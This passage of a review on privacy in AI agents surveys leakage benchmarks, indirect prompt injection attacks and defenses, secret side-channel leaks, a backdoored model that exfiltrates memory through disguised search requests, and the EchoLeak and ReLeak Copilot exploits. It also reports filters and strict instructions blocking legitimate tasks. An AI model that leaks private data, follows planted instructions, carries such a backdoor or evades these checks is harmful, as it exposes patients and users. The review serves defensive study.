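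| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | Google ADK | 95.5% | 87.3% | 95.1% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates come from a stress test. Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that encourage oversharing without requesting private data, for example by asking for a briefing that makes sense on its own. They kept only tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenClaw, had leaked. Claude Opus 5 would therefore probably leak in fewer than one in three everyday office tasks. The filter may also make models that resemble GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than others.

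Leakage varied widely by kind of data. On average, agents leaked 17.1 percent of protected credit card details and 29.4 percent of Social Security numbers, but 76.5 percent of booking details and 84.7 percent of personal preferences. They also leaked medical conditions relatively rarely. An agent might therefore withhold the word "epilepsy" but still mention that Ruth needs a ride because she can't drive.

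PrivacyBench, by Staab and colleagues, comes closer to testing continuous use. It has 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new emails, notes and calendar entries arriving between tasks. The researchers added traps, such as a private fact inside a message that the agent has to forward, but they didn't filter for tasks that had caused a leak. Six models leaked on 10.5 to 31.9 percent of tasks. They completed 13.0 to 52.9 percent of sequences without a leak, which is close to what we would expect if leaks on the six tasks were independent of each other.

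A user could easily overlook most of these leaks. In a pilot study with OpenClaw, Staab and colleagues found 87 privacy failures in 240 tasks, and in 67 of those failures the agent had completed the task successfully. One agent scheduled a meeting to dismiss an employee and told that employee about the covert investigation that had led to the dismissal.

### Whose norms the tests use

The people in these studies' records are invented, so nobody could ask them what they wanted kept private. Guo and colleagues had a language model judge each disclosure as three characters: one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They protected a fact only if all three objected, and then had a model check the decision against the text of a privacy law. Requiring agreement removes many borderline cases, so agents that fail are probably failing on fairly clear ones. But one model played all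 three characters, so their judgments aren't independent, and a real clinic may have customs that no law mentions. The judgments may also differ from a patient's own wishes, since someone like Ruth might want her neurologist's office to tell her sister everything.

### Agents that fetch more than they need

A leak often starts when an agent opens a record it doesn't need. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,182 cases where the agent could always finish the task with a narrower request. In one case, the agent needs two of a patient's blood test results. It can request only those two fields from the database, or it can use an asterisk to get the whole record, including a national identity number and home address.

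Ten agents fetched out-of-scope data in 6.8 to 52.0 percent of cases, depending on the agent. Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest rate but completed only 54 percent of the tasks. Agents that completed more tasks generally had higher rates, but agents with similar completion rates could differ widely. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both completed about 86 percent of the tasks, but GPT-5.1 fetched out-of-scope data in 20.6 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52.0 percent.

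Checking only the final answer would have missed many of these cases. In 29 percent of all cases, Claude Sonnet 4 fetched too much, left the sensitive fact out of its answer, and then disclosed it in reply to a follow-up question. In 13 percent of all cases, on average across the ten agents, the agent disclosed the sensitive fact in reply to the follow-up question even though the researchers had detected no excess fetching. The follow-up results are harder to interpret because the person asking might be entitled to know the fact.

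Labeling a record as confidential didn't reliably prevent disclosure. In the 44 cases where the sensitive text carried a warning such as "confidential", seven of the ten agents disclosed more often than in other cases, and three disclosed less often. The sample is small and the cases were not matched, so the warning may not have caused these differences. A database tool that returns only the fields needed for the current task would protect sensitive data more reliably.

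### Working out what no record states

Suppose Ruth asks an AI assistant to plan her week. Her calendar shows a neurology visit, her pharmacy account shows a new prescription, and her travel account shows that she has stopped renting cars. The assistant could infer epilepsy even if no record names it.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 210 such scenarios in a benchmark called TOP-Bench. On average, the models stated the sensitive conclusion in 90.24 percent of them. Each scenario also had a harmless version, in which an extra fact explained the clues away, such as that a prescription belonged to the user's father. The models still drew a false conclusion or raised a needless privacy concern in 32.86 percent of the harmless versions.

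The 90 percent figure is close to a worst case. The software put the results of every tool into the model's context at the start, so no agent had to decide which accounts to search. An agent that looked only at the calendar might not have found enough clues.

Agents can also work out who an anonymous record is about. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two small tables, one with identities and one without, that had exactly one person in common. The request was harmless, such as finding out whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77 percent of 60 such tasks, o4-mini in 40 percent and GPT-5 in 13 percent.

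The researchers chose tasks for this test that required both tables, so matching some records may have been a reasonable way to do the work. However, when they told Claude 4.5 to protect privacy, identifications fell to 7 percent while its task score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Most of the identifications were therefore probably unnecessary.

Ko and colleagues also used real data, this time asking an agent to identify the people behind it. The agent identified ten people from 40 old AOL search histories with no names in them, and the researchers could confirm those ten from public evidence. The researchers had picked histories with many clues, so the result shows that such identification is possible but not how common it would be. Removing Ruth's name from a clinic record before an agent analyzes it may therefore not hide who she is.

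### Longer conversations and visible reasoning

An agent that remembers its user has more chances to disclose private information. Mireshghallah describes CIMemories, a benchmark of made-up user profiles. In it, a model leaked nothing at first, but leakage rose to 20 percent as the model handled 50 requests, so a test with one request per user would have missed the problem.

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) used the same profiles, each with about 147 facts, in conversations between two agents. The second agent played someone the first had to deal with, such as a landlord or psychiatrist. Leakage was up to three times higher with six turns than with one. Models that shared more of the necessary facts also shared more of the inappropriate ones. Qwen3 4B shared 45.6 percent of the necessary facts and 4.7 percent of the inappropriate ones, while Llama 3.1 8B shared 24.5 and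 0.8 percent.

Sharma and colleagues report that models that write out their reasoning before answering leak more, though the differences were small. The reasoning version of Qwen3 8B leaked 2.2 percent of inappropriate facts, compared with 1.8 percent for the ordinary version, but it also shared more of the necessary facts (33.0 percent compared with 27.8 percent). It seems to have shared more information in general, rather than being worse at distinguishing the two kinds of fact. In TOP-Bench, reasoning increased leakage from 80.95 to 94.76 percent in the larger Qwen3 model but slightly reduced it in the smaller one.

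El Yagoubi and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Leaky Thoughts*, which found that reasoning models often put sensitive user data in their reasoning even when the final answer looks safe. In their own sample, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's logs, which include its reasoning, contained private data the task did not need in 85 percent of scenarios, compared with 74 percent for its tool calls. This is a leak only if someone who should not see the data can read the logs.

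### Defenses that rely on the model's judgment

The easiest defense is to instruct the model to protect privacy. A developer can also train the model to withhold information, or have a second model check what the first one writes. The table compares instructions and checking models with a simple program that masks every private field the task doesn't require.

| Defense | What the test measured | Before | After | Effect on tasks |
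|---|---|---|---|---|
| General privacy instruction | Leaks in final answers (El Yagoubi and colleagues) | 48% | 19% | Not reported |
| General privacy instruction | Leaks in internal channels (same study) | 31% | 29% | Not reported |
| Instruction that lists protected data | Excess fetching by GPT-5.1 (Zhang and colleagues) | 20.6% | 11.8% | Not reported |
| Instruction not to infer private facts | Combined facts, average of eight models (Qiao and colleagues) | 90.2% | 46.6% | Not measured |
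| Privacy instruction against linking records | Identification by Claude 4.5 in harmless tasks (Ko and colleagues) | 77% | 7% | Score fell from 0.97 to 0.92 |
| Checking model (LlamaGuard) | Leaks in final answers (El Yagoubi and colleagues) | 48% | 6% | Not reported |
| Checking model (LlamaGuard) | Leaks in internal channels (same study) | 31% | 30% | Not reported |
| Program that masks unneeded fields | Leaks in internal channels (same study) | 31.5% | 2.4% | Success fell from 78.6% to 73.9% |

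Instructions seem to work best when they name the exact behavior to avoid. Zhang and colleagues tried three instructions on Llama 3.3 70B. One that asked the model to consider whether information was private reduced excess fetching from 29.4 to 22.9 percent, and one that listed the protected categories reduced it to 16.8 percent. In PrivacyBench, where the right decision depends on who receives which information, a basic privacy instruction changed the share of leak-free tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points and sometimes lowered it.

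A strict instruction can also stop legitimate work. In Ko and colleagues' test, when the user asked for a particular person's record, as a fraud investigator might, the instruction cut Claude 4.5's task score from 0.99 to 0.45 and GPT-5's from 0.87 to 0.82. Both models identified almost no one under the instruction.

Training could make an agent's restraint depend less on how a prompt is worded. Sharma and colleagues describe CI-RL, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason about whether a disclosure suits its context, and PrivAct, which trains groups of agents on examples of preferred behavior. The gap in excess fetching between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that training can make a large difference without reducing task completion. But the models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which part of their training was responsible.

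A checking model can protect only the channels it examines, so LlamaGuard, which examined final answers, did almost nothing for messages and memory. PrivacyFlow runs before the agent acts. It checks where each piece of data came from, why the agent would send it, and what the recipient could work out by combining it with what they already know. It then removes unnecessary details, blocks the action or asks the user.

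This raised the share of leak-free sequences in PrivacyBench by 22.1 to 55.2 percentage points, and Staab and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful. Asking the user let agents complete more authorized tasks but gave the user more decisions to make. A simulation can't show whether busy users would read later questions as carefully as the first.

The masking program had the best result on internal channels, but the researchers gave it a list of the fields each task required, the same kind of list they used to score the agents. A clinic would have to write its own list for every kind of task, and a list that is too short stops agents from working together. When El Yagoubi and colleagues blocked all sharing of sensitive data between agents in 50 scenarios, task success fell to between 35 and 65 percent.

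## Tests of agents under attack and of their defenses

Suppose someone who wants Ruth Hale's diagnosis emails the clinic to ask about opening hours. The email also contains instructions for the assistant to look up Ruth's record and send it to an outside address. The assistant reads the email because it answers the clinic's inbox. If it follows the instructions, it searches the database with the clinic's permissions, which brings Ruth's record into its context, and then uses the email tool to send her diagnosis. The attacker doesn't need an account at the clinic. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from instructions that an attacker types to the model directly.

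The attack works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight to give it. An injection exploits the same ability to follow written instructions that makes models useful.

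### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The clinic's assistant meets all three because it opens charts, reads email from strangers, and sends email.

Removing any one condition stops this kind of theft. An assistant that answers strangers' email but can't open charts can't leak them. If it can open charts but reads only what clinic staff have written, an outsider can't slip instructions to it. Outside communication is the hardest condition to remove completely, because an agent can send data out without an email tool. It can put the stolen text in the web address of an image it loads or of a link it gives the user to click.

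Most useful assistants need all three abilities, so developers usually try to make the attack fail rather than remove one. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate he considers inadequate in web security.

### How AgentDojo keeps score

Many tests of these defenses use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as summarizing the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to the attacker. Pairing each task with every goal in the same setting gave 629 cases. In each case, the software plants the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and then runs the agent on the user's task.

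The benchmark reports three numbers:

- **Benign utility:** the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- **Attack success rate:** the share of cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

AgentDojo uses fixed code to decide each result by inspecting the simulated setting afterward, for example to see whether an email was sent, because a language model acting as judge might fall for the same injection as the agent. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also runs each attacker goal as an ordinary user request to check that the agent can carry it out, since an agent that lacks the ability can look secure. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to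 attack.

The attack success rate measures control over the agent, which is broader than leakage, because several attacker goals, such as booking the most expensive hotel in Paris, involve no private data. The standard attack is also now too weak to reveal much about current models. It succeeded in under 25 percent of cases against the best agents of 2024. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two newer models without a defense, and the attack failed in all 20 banking cases for each model.

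### Instructions, training and filters

The defenses that are easiest to add don't change the agent's design. A developer can add instructions that tell the model which text to trust, train the model on examples of attacks, or have a separate model screen incoming text. All of these can appear to work very well against fixed attacks, but a real attacker can study a defense and adapt the attack to it.

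Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defenses this way, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. In their main method for agents, a program tries an injection on the defended agent and scores the result. A language model then rewrites the injection for the next attempt. The table shows their results for prompt injection.

| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
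|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens text for attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

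Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against the two prompting defenses and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. The rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues didn't use the same models and tests throughout. They also gave the attacker generous help, including the filters' confidence scores. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while human participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them.

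*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained to resist a limited set of handwritten attacks may not resist new ones, even in the same scenario. Google therefore trained Gemini on a much wider range of attacks and scenarios.

Filters can also block legitimate work. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the PIGuard filter with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a model that already resisted more than 90 percent of fixed attacks. PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. Adaptive attacks still succeeded in 8.2 percent of cases, a higher rate than fixed attacks had achieved without the filter.

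An injection is more likely to work when the user's request is vague, such as "deal with whatever is in the inbox", than when it is specific, such as "tell Ruth her appointment is on Tuesday at 10". In the same study's banking tests on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent and 13.9 percent when the user specified it fully.

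### Competitions and stronger attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, including some in healthcare and finance. For an attempt to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to carry out a harmful action and then give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

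A rate of 0.5 percent is one success in 200 attempts, and an attacker can send 200 emails. Successes also kept coming at a roughly constant pace throughout the competition. But participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which tool call they needed, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Someone who emails the clinic usually can't see what the assistant did with the message.

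Newer models do much better on this test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which attacks carried over from the competition succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those attacks were written for older models, so Kurakin and colleagues tested new ones by having 16 AI agents work in teams, share notes and make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the target model resisted attack when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

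| Model under attack | Held out for 150 attempts | Held out for all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1 | 1 |

When the attackers ran on weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. A model's resistance can therefore decline over time, even if the model doesn't change, as attackers get access to better models.

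These figures don't predict how often an attacker could steal a chart. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model follows planted text, separately from whether it can recognize something malicious. A model might refuse to email a diagnosis. They also turned off Gemini's usual defenses. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with those defenses on, the attackers succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with at most 25 attempts per scenario.

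### Rules on tool calls

A different approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and limit what it can then do. *Progent* (2025) describes software that checks each tool call against a policy. Some of the policy's rules are general, such as one that always allows harmless read-only tools. Others apply to one task, and a language model can write and update them as the work proceeds. For Ruth's booking, the policy might allow one calendar entry and one email to her address. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions its task requires.

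*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports an independent rerun of Progent on AgentDojo with handwritten policies. No attack succeeded, and the agent under attack completed 59.7 percent of cases in the banking setting and 88.5 percent in the office setting. The rerun didn't test model-written policies, which could contain errors that a careful person would not make. If a model updates the policy after reading untrusted text, the attacker can also try to manipulate that model.

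*aiAuthZ* found that a strict list can block legitimate work. Its gateway, which runs on a separate machine from the agent, blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary banking tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 percent for both models. The attack success rate was already zero without the gateway, so the benchmark's scores show no security benefit from it. But the gateway also blocked seven tool calls directed by the attacker. An agent can partly obey an attacker and still have an attack success rate of zero, because the benchmark counts only goals the attacker fully achieves.

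Least privilege works best when the list of allowed recipients is short. If the assistant may email any patient, a rule about which tools it can call won't stop it from sending one patient's diagnosis to another. To prevent that, the software also has to track where the words in the message came from.

### What information-flow control costs in completed tasks

FIDES does this by labeling data and checking the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues compared it with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o in both. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, and the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

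| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stop the attacks regardless of which agent they protect. FIDES helps the agent keep working under those checks by hiding untrusted text from the model that makes decisions. Task completion, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, falls from about 82 percent for the ordinary agent to about 52 percent for FIDES with checks. The gap is smaller under attack, and in the office setting FIDES completed slightly more tasks than the ordinary agent (64.0 percent against 62.8), because an injection also diverts an undefended agent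 from its task.

Some of this loss comes from the model's mistakes, such as confusing the names of hidden variables, and a better model reduces that part. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. The rest of the loss comes from the policy. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a bill and follow its instructions, which a rule against acting on untrusted text forbids. In the banking and Slack settings, the right sequence of tool calls depended on the content of the data in more than 40 percent of tasks, compared with 5 percent in the office setting. Such tasks are probably hard for CaMeL too, because its plan is fixed.

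The zeros should be interpreted cautiously because Costa and colleagues chose their labels to match the benchmark's attacks. They still differ in kind from a low score for a trained model or a filter, because more persuasive wording can fool the model inside FIDES but can't change a label. To get Ruth's diagnosis out, an attacker would need a wrong label, a policy that allows the flow, or a channel the software doesn't check.

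### Persistent questions from the other side

Many agents talk to people outside the organization as part of their work, so an attacker can sometimes get private information by asking for it repeatedly, without planting instructions.

Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025), in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, built a test called CMPL around multi-turn conversations. In one scenario, a hospital's agent answers questions from an insurer verifying a claim. The agent's context contains the patient's whole profile, with each fact marked as shareable or not. Another language model plays the insurer and tries to learn a protected fact, such as the family's medical history, within 100 turns. After each reply, this model reviews the conversation and chooses a new approach. It might start with general questions about risk factors, then ask whether new rules require details about inherited conditions.

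The agent revealed the family history in 75 percent of conversations with an attacker that planned one step at a time, and in 65 percent with one that planned several steps ahead. An earlier single-question attack, repeated as many times, succeeded in 15 percent. When the agent was scheduling a job interview and had to protect the candidate's other appointments, the new attackers succeeded in 35 to 55 percent of conversations and the earlier attacks never did. The multi-step attacker also did better with a stronger model, as its success rate rose from 55 percent with an 8-billion-parameter model to 90 percent with a 70-billion-parameter one.

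Each rate comes from only 20 patients or candidates, so a result of 75 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 53 to 89 percent. The agent also ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, which is now an old model. The difference between honest and attacking partners is more informative than the exact rates. With an honest partner, these agents finished in two to five turns and leaked nothing, while attackers deliberately delayed finishing the task and often needed ten turns or more. Limiting conversation length might prevent many of these leaks, though Das and colleagues didn't test this.

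The agent can also reveal a fact without stating it. In a version about mental health, the attacker made a correct, high-confidence guess in 70 percent of conversations. In one of them, the agent mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker inferred depression. But the attacker also guessed a mental health condition for every patient who had none. A real insurer who reasoned this way would sometimes believe that a healthy person had a condition, and that false belief could do as much damage as a true one.

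The insurer's claim didn't require the family history, so the hospital had no reason to give it to the agent. If access control had returned only the fields needed for the claim, the attacker couldn't have extracted the family history from the agent.

### Secrets that show up in unrelated answers

In CMPL, the agent says something about the protected subject. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that a model can reveal a secret even while discussing an unrelated topic.

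Suppose the assistant's context contains the four-digit PIN for Ruth's patient account, with an instruction never to reveal it. A caller asks for the PIN and the assistant refuses. The caller then makes a harmless-looking request for a list of random four-digit numbers. Every token the model writes depends on the whole context, including the PIN, so the PIN may slightly change which numbers it chooses.

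To exploit this, the attacker first puts secrets of their own choosing in the context of the same public model, collects its answers to ordinary requests, and trains a small model to work out the secret from the answers. They then send similar requests to the victim's assistant, seeing only text as any customer would, and feed the replies to the small model.

Fairoze and colleagues tried this on eight commercial models, all of which refused to state the secret when asked. With two-digit secrets, the attack recovered the exact number every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, it recovered 82 percent from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44 percent from Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing detectable at that length. These are best-case results for the attack, because the researchers reported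 whichever requests and number of replies worked best for each model.

They suggest that the cause is the model's effort to keep the secret. They define

suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret / how often it would by chance)

A suppression of 1 means that the model never writes the secret number, even when listing numbers at random. Across the eight models, those that suppressed more tended to leak more. When several numbers were in the context, the attack could recover only the one the model was told to protect. Avoiding a single number out of 10,000 would be very hard to notice in a short list, so the distortion must extend to other numbers. Suppression doesn't fully explain the leakage, since Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more.

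If the theory is right, a firmer warning can increase leakage. With Claude Opus 4.6, the attack's guess for each digit was correct 5.4 percent of the time when the instruction was one short line, no better than chance, and 64.3 percent of the time when the instruction was a long, emphatic policy.

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, found a similar leak in a downloadable model, Qwen3-8B. Their attacker has a copy of the weights and knows the wording of the instructions, so the attacker needs no practice. The attacker inserts each candidate PIN into the instructions and calculates how likely the model would be to write the lists of even numbers it actually wrote. With about 20 lists, this recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, even though the researchers had discarded every list that contained the PIN or a near copy. The attack worked far less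 well on two other models, recovering one of six PINs from one and none of six from the other.

In this study, stricter instructions helped. On an easier test with five possible answers, where guessing would be right 20 percent of the time, the attack was right 79.2 percent of the time with an ordinary secrecy instruction and 44.0 percent when the instructions warned that someone would check for leakage. The two studies used different models and wordings, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but neither identified a wording that is known to be safe.

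For Ruth, a PIN is at greater risk than a diagnosis. Both attacks need a number of known length and a model that will write long lists of numbers, and Fairoze and colleagues learned almost nothing from open-ended requests. They also tested personal facts from one invented user's profile. Their program used an ordinary piece of writing by Claude Opus 4.6 to predict whether a particular memory, such as a health condition, had been in the context. It flagged 63.8 percent of the memories that were there and 31.9 percent of those that weren't. That is better than guessing, but an employer who relied on one such result would often be wrong about Ruth.

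### Why withholding is a weak defense

CMPL and the number experiments test systems in which software puts private data into the model's context and relies on the model not to reveal it. A simple alternative is to have ordinary code check the answer before anyone receives it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default settings all revealed every secret they held. When application code checked the output, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

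Such a check works when the secret has a known form and appears in the text. It can't pick out a PIN from a list of other numbers. An attacker can also ask for the secret in an encoded form. In another experiment by Fairoze and colleagues, an injection made a personal assistant express each digit of a Social Security number as a count of punctuation marks. The attack recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model had disclosed the number in 350 direct requests. Gemini never wrote out the number in plain text, but Claude almost always did while encoding it, so a check of all Claude's output could have caught the leak.

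The number experiments show that harmless-looking text can still depend on a secret in the context. This also helps justify labeling text by its origin, though the practice can seem excessive when FIDES blocks a calendar title as bland as "See you on Tuesday". The clinic could avoid both the leak and the refusal by keeping the chart away from any model that writes to outsiders. A PIN never needs to be in a model's context, because ordinary software can compare what the caller types with the stored number.

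### A model trained to send data out

All of these defenses assume that the clinic's model can at worst be tricked. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, consider a model that an attacker has built to steal data. The attacker fine-tunes an open model, adds a hidden behavior known as a backdoor, and publishes it as a specialist assistant, for example for people who care for relatives with dementia. The model behaves normally until a user mentions certain ordinary terms from that field. It then reads the user's stored details from memory and sends them, encoded, to the attacker's server in what looks like a routine search request, while still giving the user a helpful answer.

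In tests on three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the backdoor worked on more than 94 percent of the questions that contained the chosen terms. When it required two or more terms, it activated by mistake on at most 0.3 percent of general questions. The models' scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1 percent, so a clinic that compared these scores with those of the original models would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

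The server's reply can also steer the conversation toward details the attacker still lacks. In Zhang and Pei's tests, which involved no real users, 81 to 87 percent of such replies got past software that ranks search results and filters out injections. From this they estimate that five turns would expose about 7.8 of 10 personal details if the user always cooperated, but only 2.6 if the chance of continuing at each turn were one in two.

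This case falls between model-level and system-level leakage. The weights contain the attacker's instructions, but Ruth's details come only from memory. Disconnecting the memory or replacing the model with a clean one stops the leak. Training with differential privacy wouldn't help, because Ruth's data was never in the training set.

Injection filters check the agent's inputs, but this leak occurs through its outgoing requests. Zhang and Pei recommend, but didn't test, allowing search tools to contact only approved servers, inspecting outgoing requests for long encoded strings, and preventing any single process from both reading memory and contacting the internet. The label checks in FIDES should also block the request if the search tool isn't authorized to receive the data in memory. Those checks run in ordinary software outside the model, so they apply whether the leak is caused by an attacker's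 email or by the model's training.

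## Security reports on agent products in use

The agents in those tests worked in simulated offices with invented records. Security researchers also attack products that companies and the public already use, and they usually tell the vendor first so that it can fix the flaw. Their reports can show that private data could leak from a real product while its usual defenses were running.

Agent products have leaked data because an outsider planted instructions, an agent could read more than its job required, or an agent used a careless method to finish an ordinary task.

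### Emails that made Copilot send data out

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the company's data. It searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and puts what it finds in the model's context. Since anyone can email the employee, a stranger's text can end up in the same context as confidential files.

In 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security showed how an attack they named EchoLeak could steal data through Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the attacker sends an employee one email containing a prompt injection. The employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the search may retrieve the email. If it does, the model follows the email's instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in the context, and writes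 it into the web address of an image. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker's server.

The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any emails or files Copilot had fetched, but not files Copilot had not opened.

The email got past four safeguards. Microsoft's injection filter missed it because it read like instructions to a human employee and never mentioned AI. Another filter removed links to outside sites but didn't recognize every link format. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that passed requests on to other servers. Copilot normally names its sources, but the email included an instruction not to cite it.

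Ravia describes a demonstration and reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. According to Willison (2025), Aim reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025 and the fix was in place by June 11. Willison also calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those attacks leaked data when someone clicked a link, and EchoLeak's main advance was that it didn't need the click.

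Cato Networks bought Aim that September, and the same team later found three more ways to get data out of Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published them on December 3, 2026. All three start with an unread email, as Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains, but the data leaves by different routes:

| Route | How the data left | Date of Microsoft's fix |
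|---|---|---|
| Image | Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image address that contained the data | November 15 |
| Generated file | Copilot saved a document with the data inside a link, and Microsoft's background software later processed the document | November 11 |
| Code | Copilot ran a program that sent the data to an outside server | September 17 |

Copilot runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the sandbox could access the network, although Microsoft had documented that it could not. Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

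Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft therefore took four to seven weeks to fix the code route and 12 to 16 weeks to fix the image route. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knows of no real attack that used any of the three flaws.

### Which defenses would have stopped the Copilot attacks

The stolen data came from mailboxes and files, not from the model's weights, so training with differential privacy would have made no difference.

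Access control would have helped only a little, because Copilot searched on behalf of an employee who had permission to read the results. Tighter permissions could have reduced the loss by limiting the files an attack could reach through that employee.

Information-flow control is a better match, since the attacker is not permitted to read the company's files. But it works only if the software checks the channel the attacker uses. In EchoLeak, Copilot sent its answer to the employee, who was entitled to read it, and the data leaked when the browser loaded the image. To prevent this, the software would have to treat an image address as a message to whoever receives the request, and account for the possibility that an approved Microsoft service could forward that request to a stranger.

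The leak through the generated file is harder to stop because saving a document for the employee looks like an ordinary internal step, and the data left only when another program processed the document. A defense would have to keep the label on the document in storage and make the other program check it before contacting any server.

For the code route, the sandbox was already a simple form of flow control, but it had a flaw. An integrity check could have added a second barrier by refusing to run code that a stranger's email had influenced. It would also block some legitimate work, such as analyzing a spreadsheet from a customer.

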